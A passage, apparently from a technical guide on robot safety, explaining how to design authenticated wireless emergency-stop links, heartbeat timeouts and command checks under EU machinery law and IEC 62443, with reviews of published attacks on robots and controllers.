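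The average delays are encouraging, but the unit stayed at fixed positions in a building, so the tests provide little information about the bursts of loss that occur while a robot drives between steel racks. Even 1,000 successful switchings in one setting would show only that the failure rate is at most 0.3% (at 95% confidence).

Using three links makes false stops less likely because the robot keeps running while any one of them works. However, Bluetooth and ESP-NOW share the 2.4 GHz band, so the same interference can block both and leave only LoRa to keep the robot running. LoRa messages are about 111 ms apart, so losing two in a row leaves a gap longer than the 300 ms limit. If each message independently had a 1% chance of being lost, running on LoRa alone would cause about 78 false stops a day.

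A robot with several links also needs a rule for conflicting messages. A "pressed" message on any link should stop the example robot, and a late "not pressed" message on a slower link must not cancel the stop.

### How long to wait on each link

The example robot depends on several links, and losing one is more urgent than losing another. The designer might set these limits.

| Link | Limit | What the robot does when it expires |
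|---|---|---|
| Hand-held stop and aisle buttons | 0.3 s | Stops, then cuts power to the motors |
| Remote supervisor | 1 s | Makes a normal stop and signals the fault locally |
| Fleet computer | 30 s | Drives to a parking bay and waits |

People standing near the robot rely on the hand-held stop, so its time limit has to be short. The supervisor reacts more slowly, but the robot is not allowed to keep working without an active supervisory function. The fleet computer can have a longer limit because it only assigns jobs. If it also kept robots from meeting at crossings, a 30-second limit would be far too long.

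The designer also has to decide how the robot resumes work when a lost link returns. The draft of IEC 62745 requires a deliberate action before hazardous operations resume, so the robot should not continue by itself. But sending a technician to reset it after every brief dropout would be excessive if nobody had pressed the emergency stop button. Because a press made during a dropout would not reach the robot, the hand-held unit should store every press until the robot confirms receiving it. If the unit reports no press when it reconnects, a start command from the supervisor can be enough, under the usual conditions for a remote start.

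### A button that looks live

A warehouse picker who sees a robot pushing a rack over might grab a hand-held unit from a nearby table and press its red stop button. If the shift leader logged the unit off an hour earlier, nothing happens. In the several seconds lost, the picker could have reached the stop button on the robot.

According to an article in Hoist Magazine, an untrained person who finds a radio controller left beside a machine cannot tell whether it is active or which machine it belongs to, and may waste time pressing buttons on the wrong one. The article contrasts such controllers, which trained people use, with emergency stops, which anyone nearby should be able to use easily and safely.

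ISO 13850 has included a warning about devices that people can disconnect since its first edition (ISO, 1996). The current edition covers portable control stations in clause 4.6, but the rule against confusing active and inactive devices is in clause 4.3.8. One permitted solution is a button that lights up red when active and loses its colour when inactive.

The light then becomes part of the safety system. IFA's *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from the research institute of Germany's accident insurers, considers two faults on a hand-held unit. The more serious is a light that is on when the button doesn't work, because someone may press the button and get no response. Monitoring for this fault must therefore be as reliable as the emergency stop itself, which is PL d for the example robot. The other fault is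 a light that is off when the button works, because someone may not use it. Monitoring for that fault can be one level lower, but at least PL c, so PL c is enough for the example robot. Detecting either fault must trigger the emergency stop.

IFA also wants the lit button to be as recognisable as an ordinary red one, even in direct sunlight. On a hand-held unit, the operator must be able to recognise it from up to 1 m away. If the unit also serves as a fixed station, such as in a wall holder, people must be able to recognise it from up to 5 m away, or the site can install an ordinary emergency stop beside the holder. For the 1 m distance, IFA assumes that the machine also has permanent emergency stops and that only the operator relies on the portable one.

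The draft of IEC 62745 requires the unit to indicate that it is transmitting, and a note adds that confirmation from the receiver can also be useful. For a fleet this confirmation is essential, because a unit assigned to robots 1 to 10 may show that it is transmitting while a picker points it at robot 14. The example unit should therefore light its button only while every robot on its list confirms the connection. Each robot can also show the number of its hand-held unit, so that a person beside it knows which one to use.

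## Which commands must be authenticated

Anyone who sees a robot about to hurt somebody must be able to stop it at once, even a first-time visitor. But section 3.3 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to respond "only to signals from the intended control units". To comply, the robot must authenticate commands, which means checking who or what sent them. Any check can go wrong, and a robot that wrongly rejects a stop command may injure someone. The designer must therefore decide, for each command, what the robot checks and what it does when the check fails.

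### Checking the device instead of the person

Most of the conflict disappears because the rule in section 3.3 applies to control units, not the people holding them. The example robot can accept wireless stops only from registered hand-held units and still let anyone press the red button on one. A picker who grabs the shift leader's unit needs no code, because the unit identifies itself in every heartbeat.

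The buttons on the robot's body need no electronic authentication, because a person has to stand next to the robot to press one.

Section 3.3 separately requires steps to prevent unauthorised use of the controls, but only "if necessary". Authorisation means that a particular person or device may give a particular command. It matters for starting a robot or changing its settings, but for an emergency stop the designer can treat everyone in the building as authorised.

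Section 1.1.9, "Protection against corruption", covers accidental and deliberate interference with a machine's hardware, software and data. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not lead to a hazardous situation. On the example robot, this applies to the fleet computer and a laptop that a technician plugs into the service port. The manufacturer must also identify the software and data critical for meeting the legal requirements. It must adequately protect these and any hardware that gives access to such software, such as the radio module that receives updates.

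Section 1.2.1 also requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", but the Regulation doesn't list such attempts. An outsider who gets onto the warehouse's wireless network is easy to foresee, and so is a former employee who kept a hand-held unit. An intruder who takes the robot apart at night and swaps its safety controller is a less obvious case. The risk assessment should record which attempts the manufacturer treated as reasonably foreseeable and why.

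Both sections address interference that creates a hazard. A forged stop usually causes only a delay, so neither section clearly requires protection against it. Section 3.3 is not limited to hazardous interference. If the example robot counts as remote-controlled, which is likely because it has a wireless stop and a remote supervisor, it must ignore a stop command from a stranger's transmitter even when obeying would hurt nobody.

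### Comparing two kinds of error

A robot can reject a genuine command or accept a false one, which may come from an attacker, a neighbouring site's transmitter or a faulty program. The table compares the harm of each error for the example robot.

| Command | Harm of accepting a false one | Harm of refusing a genuine one | What the robot should check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop, from a button on the robot | A few minutes of lost work | Severe injury | Nothing |
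| Stop, by radio or network | Lost work, possibly across the fleet | Severe injury, if the robot keeps moving | The device; repeated failures count as a lost link |
| Slow down | Some lost work | The robot passes people too fast | The device |
| Reset | The robot may become free to move with someone under it | Lost work | A trained person's key or card, at the robot |
| Start | The robot may drive into someone | Lost work | The device, the person and whether the area is clear |
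| Change mode | A technician within reach of the arm may lose the protection of manual mode | A repair takes longer | A key or login, at the robot |
| Change safety settings | Every later stop may be too weak, without anyone noticing | The old settings stay in force | Two people's approval, with the robot stopped |
| Update software | Any of the above, on every robot that installs the update | A known flaw stays open | The manufacturer's digital signature and a person's approval, with the robot stopped |

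Commands that make the robot more cautious should need as little checking as possible, while commands that end a precaution need more, especially if their effects last a long time or are hard to notice.

The command to return to normal speed needs the same checks as a start command, because a false one makes the robot speed up near people. A false "slow down" command is harmless only if the safety controller measures the robot's speed itself. The scanner needs a field of 0.83 m when the robot is moving at 0.5 m/s, but the robot needs 0.90 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. If the controller shrank the field to 0.83 m as soon as the command arrived, while the robot was still moving at 1.5 m/s, the robot could hit someone standing still.

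A false change of mode is dangerous in either direction. Switching from manual to automatic could set the arm moving while a technician has a hand in the gripper, and switching to manual could let someone move the arm with a safeguard turned off.

The comparison can also be written as a calculation. Suppose the robot receives a command that it cannot verify. Let p be the probability that the command is genuine, A the average harm of accepting a false one, and R the average harm of refusing a genuine one. Accepting the command does less harm on average if

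p × R > (1 − p) × A, which is the same as p > A / (A + R)

Suppose a needless stop costs €50 in lost work, while refusing a genuine emergency stop costs €50,000 on average, assuming a one-in-ten chance of an injury that costs €500,000. The robot should then obey an unverified stop command if the probability that it is genuine is at least 50/50,050, or about 0.1%. For a reset, wrongly obeying costs €50,000 and wrongly refusing costs €50, so the threshold rises to 99.9%.

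These amounts are invented, and putting a price on an injury is questionable, but the result holds even if they are far off. If a needless stop cost €5,000 instead of €50, the threshold would still be only about 9%.

A wireless stop is a special case because the robot stops anyway if it keeps rejecting the unit's messages. If someone has registered the unit incorrectly and the robot starts to reject everything the unit sends, then with a limit of 300 ms the robot travels at most another 0.45 m before it begins to brake. The designer can therefore authenticate wireless stops at little risk, provided that the robot treats a rejected message as if nothing had arrived.

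### When a forged stop does harm

The argument for obeying unverified stops assumes that needless stops cause little disruption, but an attacker can make them cause a lot. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (Shah, 2019) gives the example of a company that attacks a competitor's emergency stop software and interrupts its entire production. On the example site, one forged emergency stop sent to all forty robots would give a single technician 35 minutes of work, at 53 seconds per robot to walk round it, reset it and do the checks before the restart. Walking from one robot to the next would take additional time.

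An attacker can also lower the share of stops that are genuine. If the site has ten genuine emergency stops a year, about 10,000 forged ones would reduce that share to the 0.1% threshold. Someone who halted all forty robots every five minutes would reach the threshold in 21 hours, if the technicians could reset the robots that fast. Long before then, staff would stop trusting the function and might look for a way to disable it.

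These examples are a good reason to authenticate the device that sends a wireless stop, but not to require a code to use a stop button, since the attacker never touches one.

Authentication cannot prevent every forced stop, because anyone who jams the radio can block the heartbeats, and the robots are designed to stop without them. Shah describes a similar attack, in which jamming an autonomous vehicle's optical sensors could force it into an emergency stop. However, a jammer has to be near the warehouse, while a forged message could come from another continent if the network lets it in. The robots also recover faster from jamming, because a technician does not always have to reset them after a lost link.

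In robotic surgery, a needless stop can injure the patient, for example when an instrument halts inside the body during bleeding. In 2015, Bonaci and colleagues tested attacks on the Raven II, a research robot that a surgeon controls over a network. Shah's review sorts the attacks into three kinds by result: the robot distorted the surgeon's intended movements, the surgeon received altered feedback, or the robot carried out other actions instead of the surgeon's commands. The team also triggered the robot's automatic stop so often that a surgeon could not have continued an operation.

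The Raven II is a laboratory machine, and the tests involved no patients. The tests also predate a US law, in force since 2023, that requires a manufacturer applying to sell a new networked medical device to submit a plan for dealing with security flaws.

A stop button should not require a login, even in an operating theatre, because a robot that is tearing tissue does more damage every second. Staff in the room need a wired stop that works immediately, and a way to withdraw the instruments by hand afterwards. But the robot can restrict all network commands, including stops, to the surgeon's authenticated console.

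A forged stop command could also make a humanoid robot fall on the person beside it. A genuine stop could cause the same fall, which stricter authentication would not prevent. Having the robot kneel before its power goes off protects people in both cases.

### What attacks have achieved so far

The most serious known attack on safety controllers took place in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. Intruders planted malicious software in the controllers that shut the plant down when a process becomes dangerous. The controllers detected a fault and shut down part of the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. Nobody was injured, but only because the attack failed in a way that triggered a shutdown. If the software had run without a fault, the plant might have kept operating with its protection disabled and no sign of a problem.

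*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which researchers put a mobile robot in that condition. They attacked an industrial transport robot, the same type of machine as the example robot's base. After the attack, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. The researchers could also have disabled its emergency stop. The manufacturer acknowledged the vulnerability and has since fixed it.

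The example robot can leave the stop button on its body unauthenticated because it authenticates every change to its safety software. Anyone can stop the robot by pressing the button, but only as long as the program that reads the button is intact.

In 2021, Zhu and colleagues wrote that safety regulations did not require security measures, but section 1.1.9 of the new EU Regulation requires them. Zhu and colleagues also point out that mobile robots often have exposed network or USB ports and drive around in places with little supervision. On the example robot, a locked cover over the service port would be a cheap precaution, although a lock alone would hardly be adequate protection for the software behind it.

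Some data needs protection even though it doesn't look like a safety setting. Shah reports that Quarta and colleagues altered an industrial robot's calibration parameters, which correct for known measurement errors, and that its motor then moved erratically. The example robot calculates its speed from the diameter of its wheels. If the stored diameter were 20% too small, the safety controller would read 1.5 m/s when the robot was moving at 1.875 m/s. The stopping distance would grow from 0.90 m to 1.36 m, and every speed check would still pass. The wheel diameter therefore belongs on the list of critical data that section 1.1.9 requires.

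False movement commands have also worked in tests. In 2019 the security company Trend Micro published tests of radio remote controls from seven manufacturers, used for cranes and other industrial machines. Its researchers could operate machines without the genuine remote control, and could keep triggering the emergency stop, which left a machine unusable. Some of the manufacturers have since issued fixes, and the draft revision of IEC 62745, the standard for wireless machine controls, now includes cybersecurity provisions. But old remote controls can stay in use for many years, so a site should ask the manufacturer about each model it owns.

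Other robots were open to anyone on the internet. Shah reports that DeMarinis and colleagues searched the public internet for computers running the Robot Operating System (ROS). One scan found 15, 11 of them in cloud providers' networks. Some were connected to simulators, but others appeared to be real robots that a stranger could have moved. Support for the first generation of ROS ended in May 2025. Its successor, ROS 2, can authenticate the programs that exchange commands, but only if the developer switches this on.

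In September 2025, the researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a vulnerability in several models that companies are now buying from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree, including the G1 humanoid. It let someone nearby take complete control of a robot's computer, and that robot could then compromise others within range. Unitree said soon afterwards that it had completed most of the fixes.

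Ding and colleagues' work cell also uses the G1, where the stop command goes through a program on the robot's computer and no contactor cuts the power. An attacker who controlled that computer could make the robot ignore an authenticated stop command. Security is therefore as strong a reason as ordinary faults to use a separate safety controller.

Apart from the 2017 attack, all of these were tests by researchers. They show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. The December 2025 draft of EN 50742, the planned standard on protection against corruption, states in its introduction that nobody can predict how likely a vulnerability is to be exploited, and that a manufacturer can therefore assess the risk only by its effect on functional safety.

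### Security measures must not block a stop

IEC 62443 is a series of cybersecurity standards for industrial automation and control systems. Part 3-3 covers whole systems and Part 4-2 covers individual components. The edition of Part 3-3 published by the Bureau of Indian Standards says that security measures should not be able to cause "loss of essential services and functions, including emergency procedures", and that measures common in office IT often can cause such losses. For example, locking an account after five wrong passwords, which is sensible for email, could leave a supervisor at a control desk unable to stop a robot.

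Clause 4.2 of Part 3-3, which IEC (2013) titles "Support of essential functions", turns this principle into specific requirements. The most important ones for the example robot are these:

| Requirement | What it means for the example robot |
|---|---|
| Access controls must not lock out accounts used for essential functions, even temporarily | After five wrong passwords the supervisor's screen may refuse to send a start, but it must still send a stop |
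| Verifying and recording an operator's actions must not significantly delay the system's response | The safety controller brakes first and writes the record afterwards |
| Identification and authentication must not prevent a safety function from starting | Nobody has to log in before pressing stop |
| In high-availability systems, the failure of a certificate authority (a service that vouches for the identity of devices) must not interrupt essential functions | The robot recognises its hand-held unit without contacting a server |
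| An attack that overloads the network must not prevent a safety function from acting | The scanner still stops the robot when the network is overloaded |

The standard sets no number for a "significant" delay, but a designer can use the stopping distance to choose one. At top speed, a 5 ms check run on the robot adds less than 1 cm to that distance, while a check that waits two seconds for a server to answer adds 3 m.

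The requirement about starting safety functions uses the process-industry term "safety instrumented function", which usually means an automatic shutdown. Applying it to a robot's emergency stop button takes some interpretation, but that interpretation is easy to defend because a login would delay a person just as it would delay a shutdown system.

"Essential function" has a wider meaning than "safety function". It includes keeping the equipment available, so an operator's ability to run a process can be essential. That makes sense in a chemical plant, where losing control for ten minutes may be dangerous. But if the manufacturer of the example robot classified the start command as essential, the start button could stay unlocked even while someone is guessing the password. The risk assessment should therefore state that stopping is an essential function and starting is not, because the robot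 endangers nobody while it stands still on a level floor.

IEC 62443 also allows a group or role to share an identity, so that authentication does not interfere during a local emergency. The hand-held unit can identify itself as "stop, aisle 3" without any record of who is carrying it. A start or reset command should be traceable to the person who gave it.

### Supervisor override and dual approval

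Part 3-3 describes a "supervisor override", in which a supervisor lifts the limits on what a user may do. The override lasts for a set time or sequence of events. "Supervisor" here means a senior user of the control system, not the remote supervisor of EU law. A specification for the example robot should avoid the phrase or define it, because a reader could easily confuse the two roles.

An override can be useful when, for example, a night-shift technician needs manual mode to free a jammed arm but has no permission to select it. The shift leader could grant a permission that expires automatically after 30 minutes. But an override can only lift limits that the site itself has set. It cannot allow the remote supervisor to raise the robot's speed limit, because section 3.2.4 of Annex III rules that out.

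Dual approval requires two people to approve an action with serious consequences before it takes effect. It suits changes to safety settings, where a small mistake can go unnoticed for months. If a technician typed 0.26 m instead of 2.66 m for the scanner's field, the robot would drive normally until somebody stepped in front of it, and then it might not stop in time. The second person should check the value against the risk assessment, because simply approving what appears on the screen would not catch the mistake.

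The guidance in Part 3-3 advises against dual approval where people need an immediate response, such as in the emergency shutdown of a process. For the same reason, no stop on the example robot should wait for a second person. A reset could wait, but a second person would add little when one technician can see all the way round the robot.

A certified product may not have supervisor override or dual approval. IEC 62443 defines four security levels according to the skill and resources of the attacker, and it requires supervisor override from level 3 and dual approval only at level 4. Advantech (2026) announced that the testing company DEKRA had assessed one of its industrial controllers at level 2, which requires neither. The announcement adds that each installation still needs its own assessment of system-level risks.

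### Which security rules apply, and from when

The 2025 edition of the robot standard has a new cybersecurity clause, which IDEC's *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026) lists as clause 5.2.16 of Part 2, the part aimed mainly at companies that install robots. The clause's wording is available only in the paid standard. The EU listed the standard in September 2026 under the old Machinery Directive, which has no equivalent of section 1.1.9, so the listing does not show whether the standard meets that section's security requirements.

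IEC TS 63074 covers security threats that could undermine a machine's safety-related control system. It is a technical specification, a document IEC publishes when a subject is not ready for a full international standard. Designers can use it to connect the safety and security risk assessments, but it does not specify which commands need authentication.

EN 50742 will probably be the most useful document for section 1.1.9. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* explains that manufacturers can choose between two approaches. Approach A starts from the machine's risk assessment and assigns each safety function a "safety-related security level" from 0 to 3. Approach B relies on IEC 62443 and suits companies that already work with it.

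Under Approach A, the level depends on how exposed the machine is, what an attacker could do and how much time the attacker would have. Level 0 is for completely isolated networks, so the example robot's wireless stop cannot qualify. An annex gives worked examples for several machines, including a radio-controlled loading crane, which closely resembles a robot with a hand-held stop.

IBF Solutions also reports that commands must demonstrably come from an authorised source, and that the machine must go into a safe state as soon as it detects an irregularity in the integrity of the safety system's data. If a single corrupted message on a radio link counted as an irregularity, interference could stop the example robot many times a day, and an attacker could stop it at will. The designer should check whether the final text allows the robot to discard a bad message and stop only when the heartbeat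 limit expires.

A manufacturer that fully complies with EN 50742 would still have to show separately that the robot responds only to its intended control units. That requirement is in section 3.3, but according to the draft's catalogue entry, the standard is meant to cover only section 1.1.9 and points (a) (malicious attempts) and (f) (logs) of section 1.2.1. The draft also excludes external systems such as the fleet computer, although it covers the robot's interface to them.

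Certified components can reduce the work. Mitsubishi Electric (2026) announced in September that one of its safety controllers had received an EU type-examination certificate under the new Regulation, which the company describes as one of the first in the world. Such a certificate covers only the controller, so it does not show that a robot's manufacturer has changed the default password or restricted who can load a new program.

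The Cyber Resilience Act is a separate EU law on products with digital elements, which include most hardware and software that connects to a network. It covers secure design, vulnerability handling and after-sale maintenance. It can therefore apply to fleet software sold as a product, as well as to the robot. Manufacturers already have to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting.

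Standards bodies are adapting IEC 62443 to this law. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to Part 4-2, changes the clause on essential functions, among others. According to iTeh Standards' *Security for industrial automation and control systems*, the amended text maps its requirements to the Act. Until that work is finished, a Part 4-2 certificate does not prove compliance with the Act, as Advantech acknowledges. CYS, the Cypriot standards body, lists two new general standards for products with digital elements, EN 40000-1-1 on vocabulary and EN 40000-1-2 on risk management.

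| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, including sections 1.1.9 and 3.3 | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026; main requirements from 11 December 2027 (Advantech) |
| ISO 10218-2, clause 5.2.16 | Published in 2025 |
| IEC TS 63074 | Published in 2023 |
| IEC 62443-3-3 | Published in 2013; CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019* (2019) has the same text |
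| IEC 62443-4-2 | European edition of 2019; amendment in draft |
| EN 50742 | Final draft, in its final vote on 5 October 2026 (IBF Solutions) |
| EN 40000-1-1 and 40000-1-2 | Final drafts; vote due to close on 9 October 2026 (CYS) |

The two EU laws start to apply almost eleven months apart. If the example robot goes on sale in March 2027, it has to meet section 1.1.9 but not yet the Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements. Units of the same model that the manufacturer supplies after 11 December 2027 have to meet both. Designing the update system for the later law from the start is cheaper than replacing it after nine months of sales.

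## Building an authenticated command link

The example robot's safety controller must check ten times a second whether the heartbeat it has just received came from the shift leader's hand-held unit. It has only milliseconds to do this, so it cannot wait for a server. If it cannot confirm the source, it must let the robot stop.

### How a message authentication code works

The hand-held unit and the robot store the same secret key, for example a random 128-bit number. To send "not pressed", the unit feeds the key and the message into a publicly known procedure that produces a short tag, the message authentication code (MAC). It transmits the message and the tag but never the key. The robot runs the same procedure on the received message with its own copy of the key and compares the result with the tag. If they match, the sender holds the key and nobody has altered the message in transit. Without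 the key, an attacker can only guess the tag. Two common procedures are HMAC, which uses a hash function, and GMAC, which uses the AES cipher.

A checksum has no key, so an attacker who changes "pressed" to "not pressed" can compute the matching checksum with the public formula, and the robot will not detect the change. Keeping the formula secret helps little, because an attacker can buy a hand-held unit and read the formula from its program.

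An encrypted command still needs a tag, because with several common ciphers, flipping one bit of the encrypted message flips the same bit of the decrypted one. An attacker who knows where the message holds the button's state can reverse that state without learning the key.

A short tag also should not replace the checksum. A good checksum detects every error of up to a certain number of bits, while a 32-bit tag misses one corrupted message in 2³², however small the error. If interference corrupts one bit in a thousand, about 11% of 120-bit heartbeats contain an error, so the tag alone would let through 2.6 × 10⁻¹¹ errors per message. That is more than 9,000 times the limit of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ calculated for the hand-held unit in "Stopping a robot over a radio or network link". A 64-bit tag would meet the limit, but the checksum would still help distinguish noise from an attack. If a message fails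 the checksum, interference probably corrupted it. If it passes the checksum but fails the tag check, it almost certainly came from a sender without the right key.

### Recorded and delayed messages

An attacker who cannot make a valid tag can still record a tagged message and resend it later. If the robot checked only the tag, it would accept a "not pressed" heartbeat recorded at nine o'clock when it was resent at ten, after the shift leader had pressed the button. To prevent this replay, the unit puts a counter in each message and includes the counter when it computes the tag. The robot accepts a message only if its counter is higher than that of the last message it accepted.

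A command's sequence number gives no protection unless the authentication tag covers it. *To Make a Robot Secure* (2015), a study of attacks on the Raven II surgical robot, found that the robot always executed the commands with the higher sequence number. An attacker could therefore give false commands higher numbers than the surgeon's.

Even an authenticated counter does not reveal a delay. An attacker can block the radio near the robot and pass on every heartbeat two seconds late, with valid tags and the numbers in order. The round-trip check for slow networks, in which the unit returns a fresh number from the robot, also detects deliberate delays, provided the number is unpredictable and the tag covers it. If the robot counted upwards, an attacker could send the unit number 500 in advance, while nobody was pressing the button, then save the answer and deliver it to the robot when someone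 was.

Time stamps avoid the round trip. *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs* (Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro, 2025) describes a command system for military unmanned vehicles in which each message carries an 8-byte time stamp and a 16-byte HMAC tag. The receiver discards duplicates and anything outside a 400 ms window. This works only while the clocks roughly agree, and the paper lists clock tampering among the threats. The example robot could also accept a "not pressed" message that is up to 400 ms old, and it travels 0.6 m in that time. A fresh number is therefore the better choice for the heartbeat.

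The counter must not wrap around to zero while the same key is in use, because every recorded message would then become valid again. At 10 messages a second, a 16-bit counter lasts 1.8 hours and a 32-bit counter lasts 13.6 years.

The counter also has to survive a power cut. If the robot loses the last number, it will accept old messages, but saving every number would wear out a flash cell that tolerates 100,000 writes in under three hours. The simplest solution is a session key. Each time the unit and robot connect, they exchange random numbers and combine them with the stored key to calculate a temporary key. The counter can then restart at zero, because messages recorded in earlier sessions carry tags made with a different key.

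### Shared keys or digital signatures

The sender creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If a robot stores only public keys, a thief who takes it apart cannot use them to forge a command.

With a MAC, both sides hold the same key, so both can produce the same tags. MAVLink, a protocol that many drones use, has optional message signing based on HMAC, but *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) points out that all devices in the network must share one key. On the example site, someone who extracted such a key from one robot could send heartbeats to the other 39. Each pair of hand-held unit and robot should therefore have its own key. Five units that can each work with all forty robots need 200 keys, which software can easily manage.

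The shared key also makes a MAC poor evidence of who gave an order. If a technician denies resetting the robot before an accident, a valid tag in the log proves little, because the robot could have generated the tag itself. A signature from the technician's card is much stronger evidence, if nobody else had the card.

Speed is the usual argument for tags. *Converging Safety and Security* (Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl, 2026) measured how much a 4-byte tag delayed messages on a small radio chip. *Authentication of Smart Grid Communications using Quantum Key Distribution* (2021) compared tags with signatures in a Python program on a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a small computer. Two other papers report signature times for smaller processors. *Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (2021) covers the nRF52840, and *Benchmarking NIST-Standardised ML-KEM and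 ML-DSA on ARM Cortex-M0+* (Chhetri, Dhakal and Gautam, 2026) covers the RP2040, a chip that costs about a dollar.

| Method | Processor | Time to create and check | Travel at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-byte tag | TI CC2650 | 0.36 ms | 0.5 mm |
| AES-based tag | Raspberry Pi 3B+ | Under 2 ms | Under 3 mm |
| RSA-4096 signature | Raspberry Pi 3B+ | 160 ms | 24 cm |
| Ed25519 signature, faster library | nRF52840 | 57 ms | 9 cm |
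| Ed25519 signature, slower library | nRF52840 | 2,798 ms | 4.2 m |
| ECDSA P-256 signature | RP2040 | 414 ms | 62 cm |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | RP2040 | 203 ms on average | 30 cm |

The tags use almost none of the heartbeat's 300 ms limit. *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) reports even shorter times in a test of electrical substation messages, about 0.010 ms for HMAC and 0.005 ms for an AES-based tag.

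Some signature schemes would make the heartbeat unworkable. Checking one ECDSA signature on the RP2040 takes 321 ms, so heartbeats that arrive every 100 ms would pile up faster than the robot could check them. ML-DSA, a standard meant to withstand quantum computers, takes an unpredictable time to sign because the signer tests each attempt and often has to start again. Chhetri and colleagues found that the fastest of 10,000 signatures took 80 ms, each further attempt added about 29 ms, and the slowest took 1,157 ms. With their average of 4.3 attempts, about one signature in eight would take longer than 300 ms, so a hand-held unit that signed its heartbeats this way would stop the robot every second or two.

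These times depend heavily on the software. On the nRF52840, one Ed25519 library is about fifty times as fast as the other, and its 57 ms would fit between two heartbeats. Chhetri and colleagues used unoptimised reference code for ML-DSA, so optimised code would be faster, although the number of attempts would still vary. Speed therefore does not rule out signatures on a well-chosen chip. Size is a harder problem, since an Ed25519 signature takes 64 bytes and an ML-DSA-44 signature 2,420, compared with 4 to 16 for a tag.

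Another method tries to combine the speed of a tag with protection against forgery by receivers. The sender broadcasts a message with a tag and reveals the key a little later, when it is too late to forge anything with it. Receivers must therefore wait for the key, a delay that *sSCADA* (2012) considers unacceptable for an emergency shutdown. If the sender reveals the key at once, someone relaying the message can alter it before passing it on. *Energy-Aware Digital Signatures for Embedded Medical Devices* (2019) adds that the method needs constantly synchronised clocks and does not let a receiver prove to others who sent a message.

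The example robot therefore uses tags for heartbeats and signatures for resets, starts, settings changes and software updates. A technician will hardly notice a 414 ms wait for a reset, and an investigator may need proof of such a command.

### How long the tag should be

A tag of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each blind guess has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of succeeding. An attacker who makes 1,000 guesses a second makes about 3.15 × 10¹⁰ in a year.

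| Tag length | Expected successes in a year |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | About 481,000 |
| 32 bits | About 7 |
| 64 bits | About 2 in a billion |

The harm from seven successful forgeries a year depends on which command is forged. One forged "not pressed" heartbeat keeps the robot running for at most another 300 ms. To keep it running after a real press, the attacker would have to succeed every 300 ms and also block every genuine "pressed" message, because the robot stores the stop as soon as one arrives. But one forged start command could move the robot into someone. A 32-bit tag can therefore be enough for a heartbeat where the radio has no room for a longer one, while commands that end a precaution need at least 64 bits, or a signature.

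The robot can also limit the number of guesses. Doebbert, Merli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security of IO-Link Wireless Communication in the Safety Domain*, assume that the receiver stops communicating with a device after three failed messages until someone reconfigures it. Three guesses at a 32-bit tag succeed with a probability of 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. They compare this with US government guidance, which limits the probability of a false acceptance to one in a million for a single attempt and one in 100,000 for all attempts within a minute. Without the limit of three, an attacker could make 60,000 attempts a minute and succeed with a probability of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, slightly above the per-minute threshold, so the short tag is adequate only with the limit.

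The drawback is that three bad messages are enough to put a robot out of service until a technician arrives. Doebbert and colleagues accept this, and an attacker close enough to send false messages could usually jam the radio anyway. But each lockout, unlike jamming, requires a technician's visit. The example robot has room for a 64-bit tag, so it can instead discard bad messages, alert the supervisor when many of them pass the checksum, and stop if no valid heartbeat arrives in time.

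Checking 1,000 forged messages a second, at 0.36 ms each, would also occupy 36% of a small processor. With ECDSA signatures, four a second would fully occupy an RP2040. The safety controller should first discard messages with the wrong length, address or counter, which takes very little work, and then check at most a fixed number of tags in each interval. *To Make a Robot Secure* proposes a similar limit on commands, because the Raven II executed each one on arrival and a burst could make it move fast and jerkily. The example robot stops if the limit on tag checks makes it drop genuine heartbeats.

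### From the button to the heartbeat

The designer can now build the link in layers, starting with the part that needs no cryptography.

The first layer is the wired stop buttons on the robot's body, which work without a key, a login or a network. No later layer may delay or disable them.

The next layer is the authenticated heartbeat, which the robot needs to keep running. The safety controller sends a random number, and the hand-held unit replies with its own identity, the robot's identity, the counter, the random number, the button's state and a tag over all of these. If the tag is valid, the reply is fresh and the button is not pressed, the controller restarts its 300 ms timer. A valid "pressed" message triggers an emergency stop at once. The controller ignores all other messages, so a reply with a wrong tag has the same effect as no reply.

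The controller that cuts the motor power has to check the tag and run the timer itself. If the planning computer checked the tags and reported "heartbeat valid" to the controller, a crash or an intruder could leave that report in place forever. *Field Notes on Deploying Research Robots in Public Spaces* (2024) describes a similar, accidental failure. A robot went out of range just before a stop command arrived, and its motor controller kept carrying out the last command it had received. The paper recommends a timer that needs constant messages, even if each one only commands zero speed.

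The table shows what an attacker can achieve against this design without a key.

| Attack | What reaches the safety controller | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the radio | Nothing | Stops after 300 ms |
| Forging or altering a heartbeat | A wrong tag | Ignores it; stops if no genuine one arrives in time |
| Replaying a heartbeat | An old counter and random number | The same |
| Delaying heartbeats | Answers that come too late | The same |
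| Replaying a reset or start | An old stop number and random number | Stays stopped |

Jamming can stop the robot but cannot start it, because a jammer only blocks messages and the robot needs a valid message to move. This holds only if the robot waits for a separate start command after the link returns. If it moved as soon as heartbeats resumed, an attacker could jam the radio, wait until somebody walked up to the stationary robot, and switch the jammer off.

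Doebbert and colleagues reach a similar result for the radio system IO-Link Wireless. They rate flooding, jamming and replay as threats to availability but not to safety, and forged messages, leaked keys and hijacked devices as threats to both. Their rating assumes a stopped machine is harmless, so it would not apply to a humanoid that falls when it stops.

### A reset that fits only one stop

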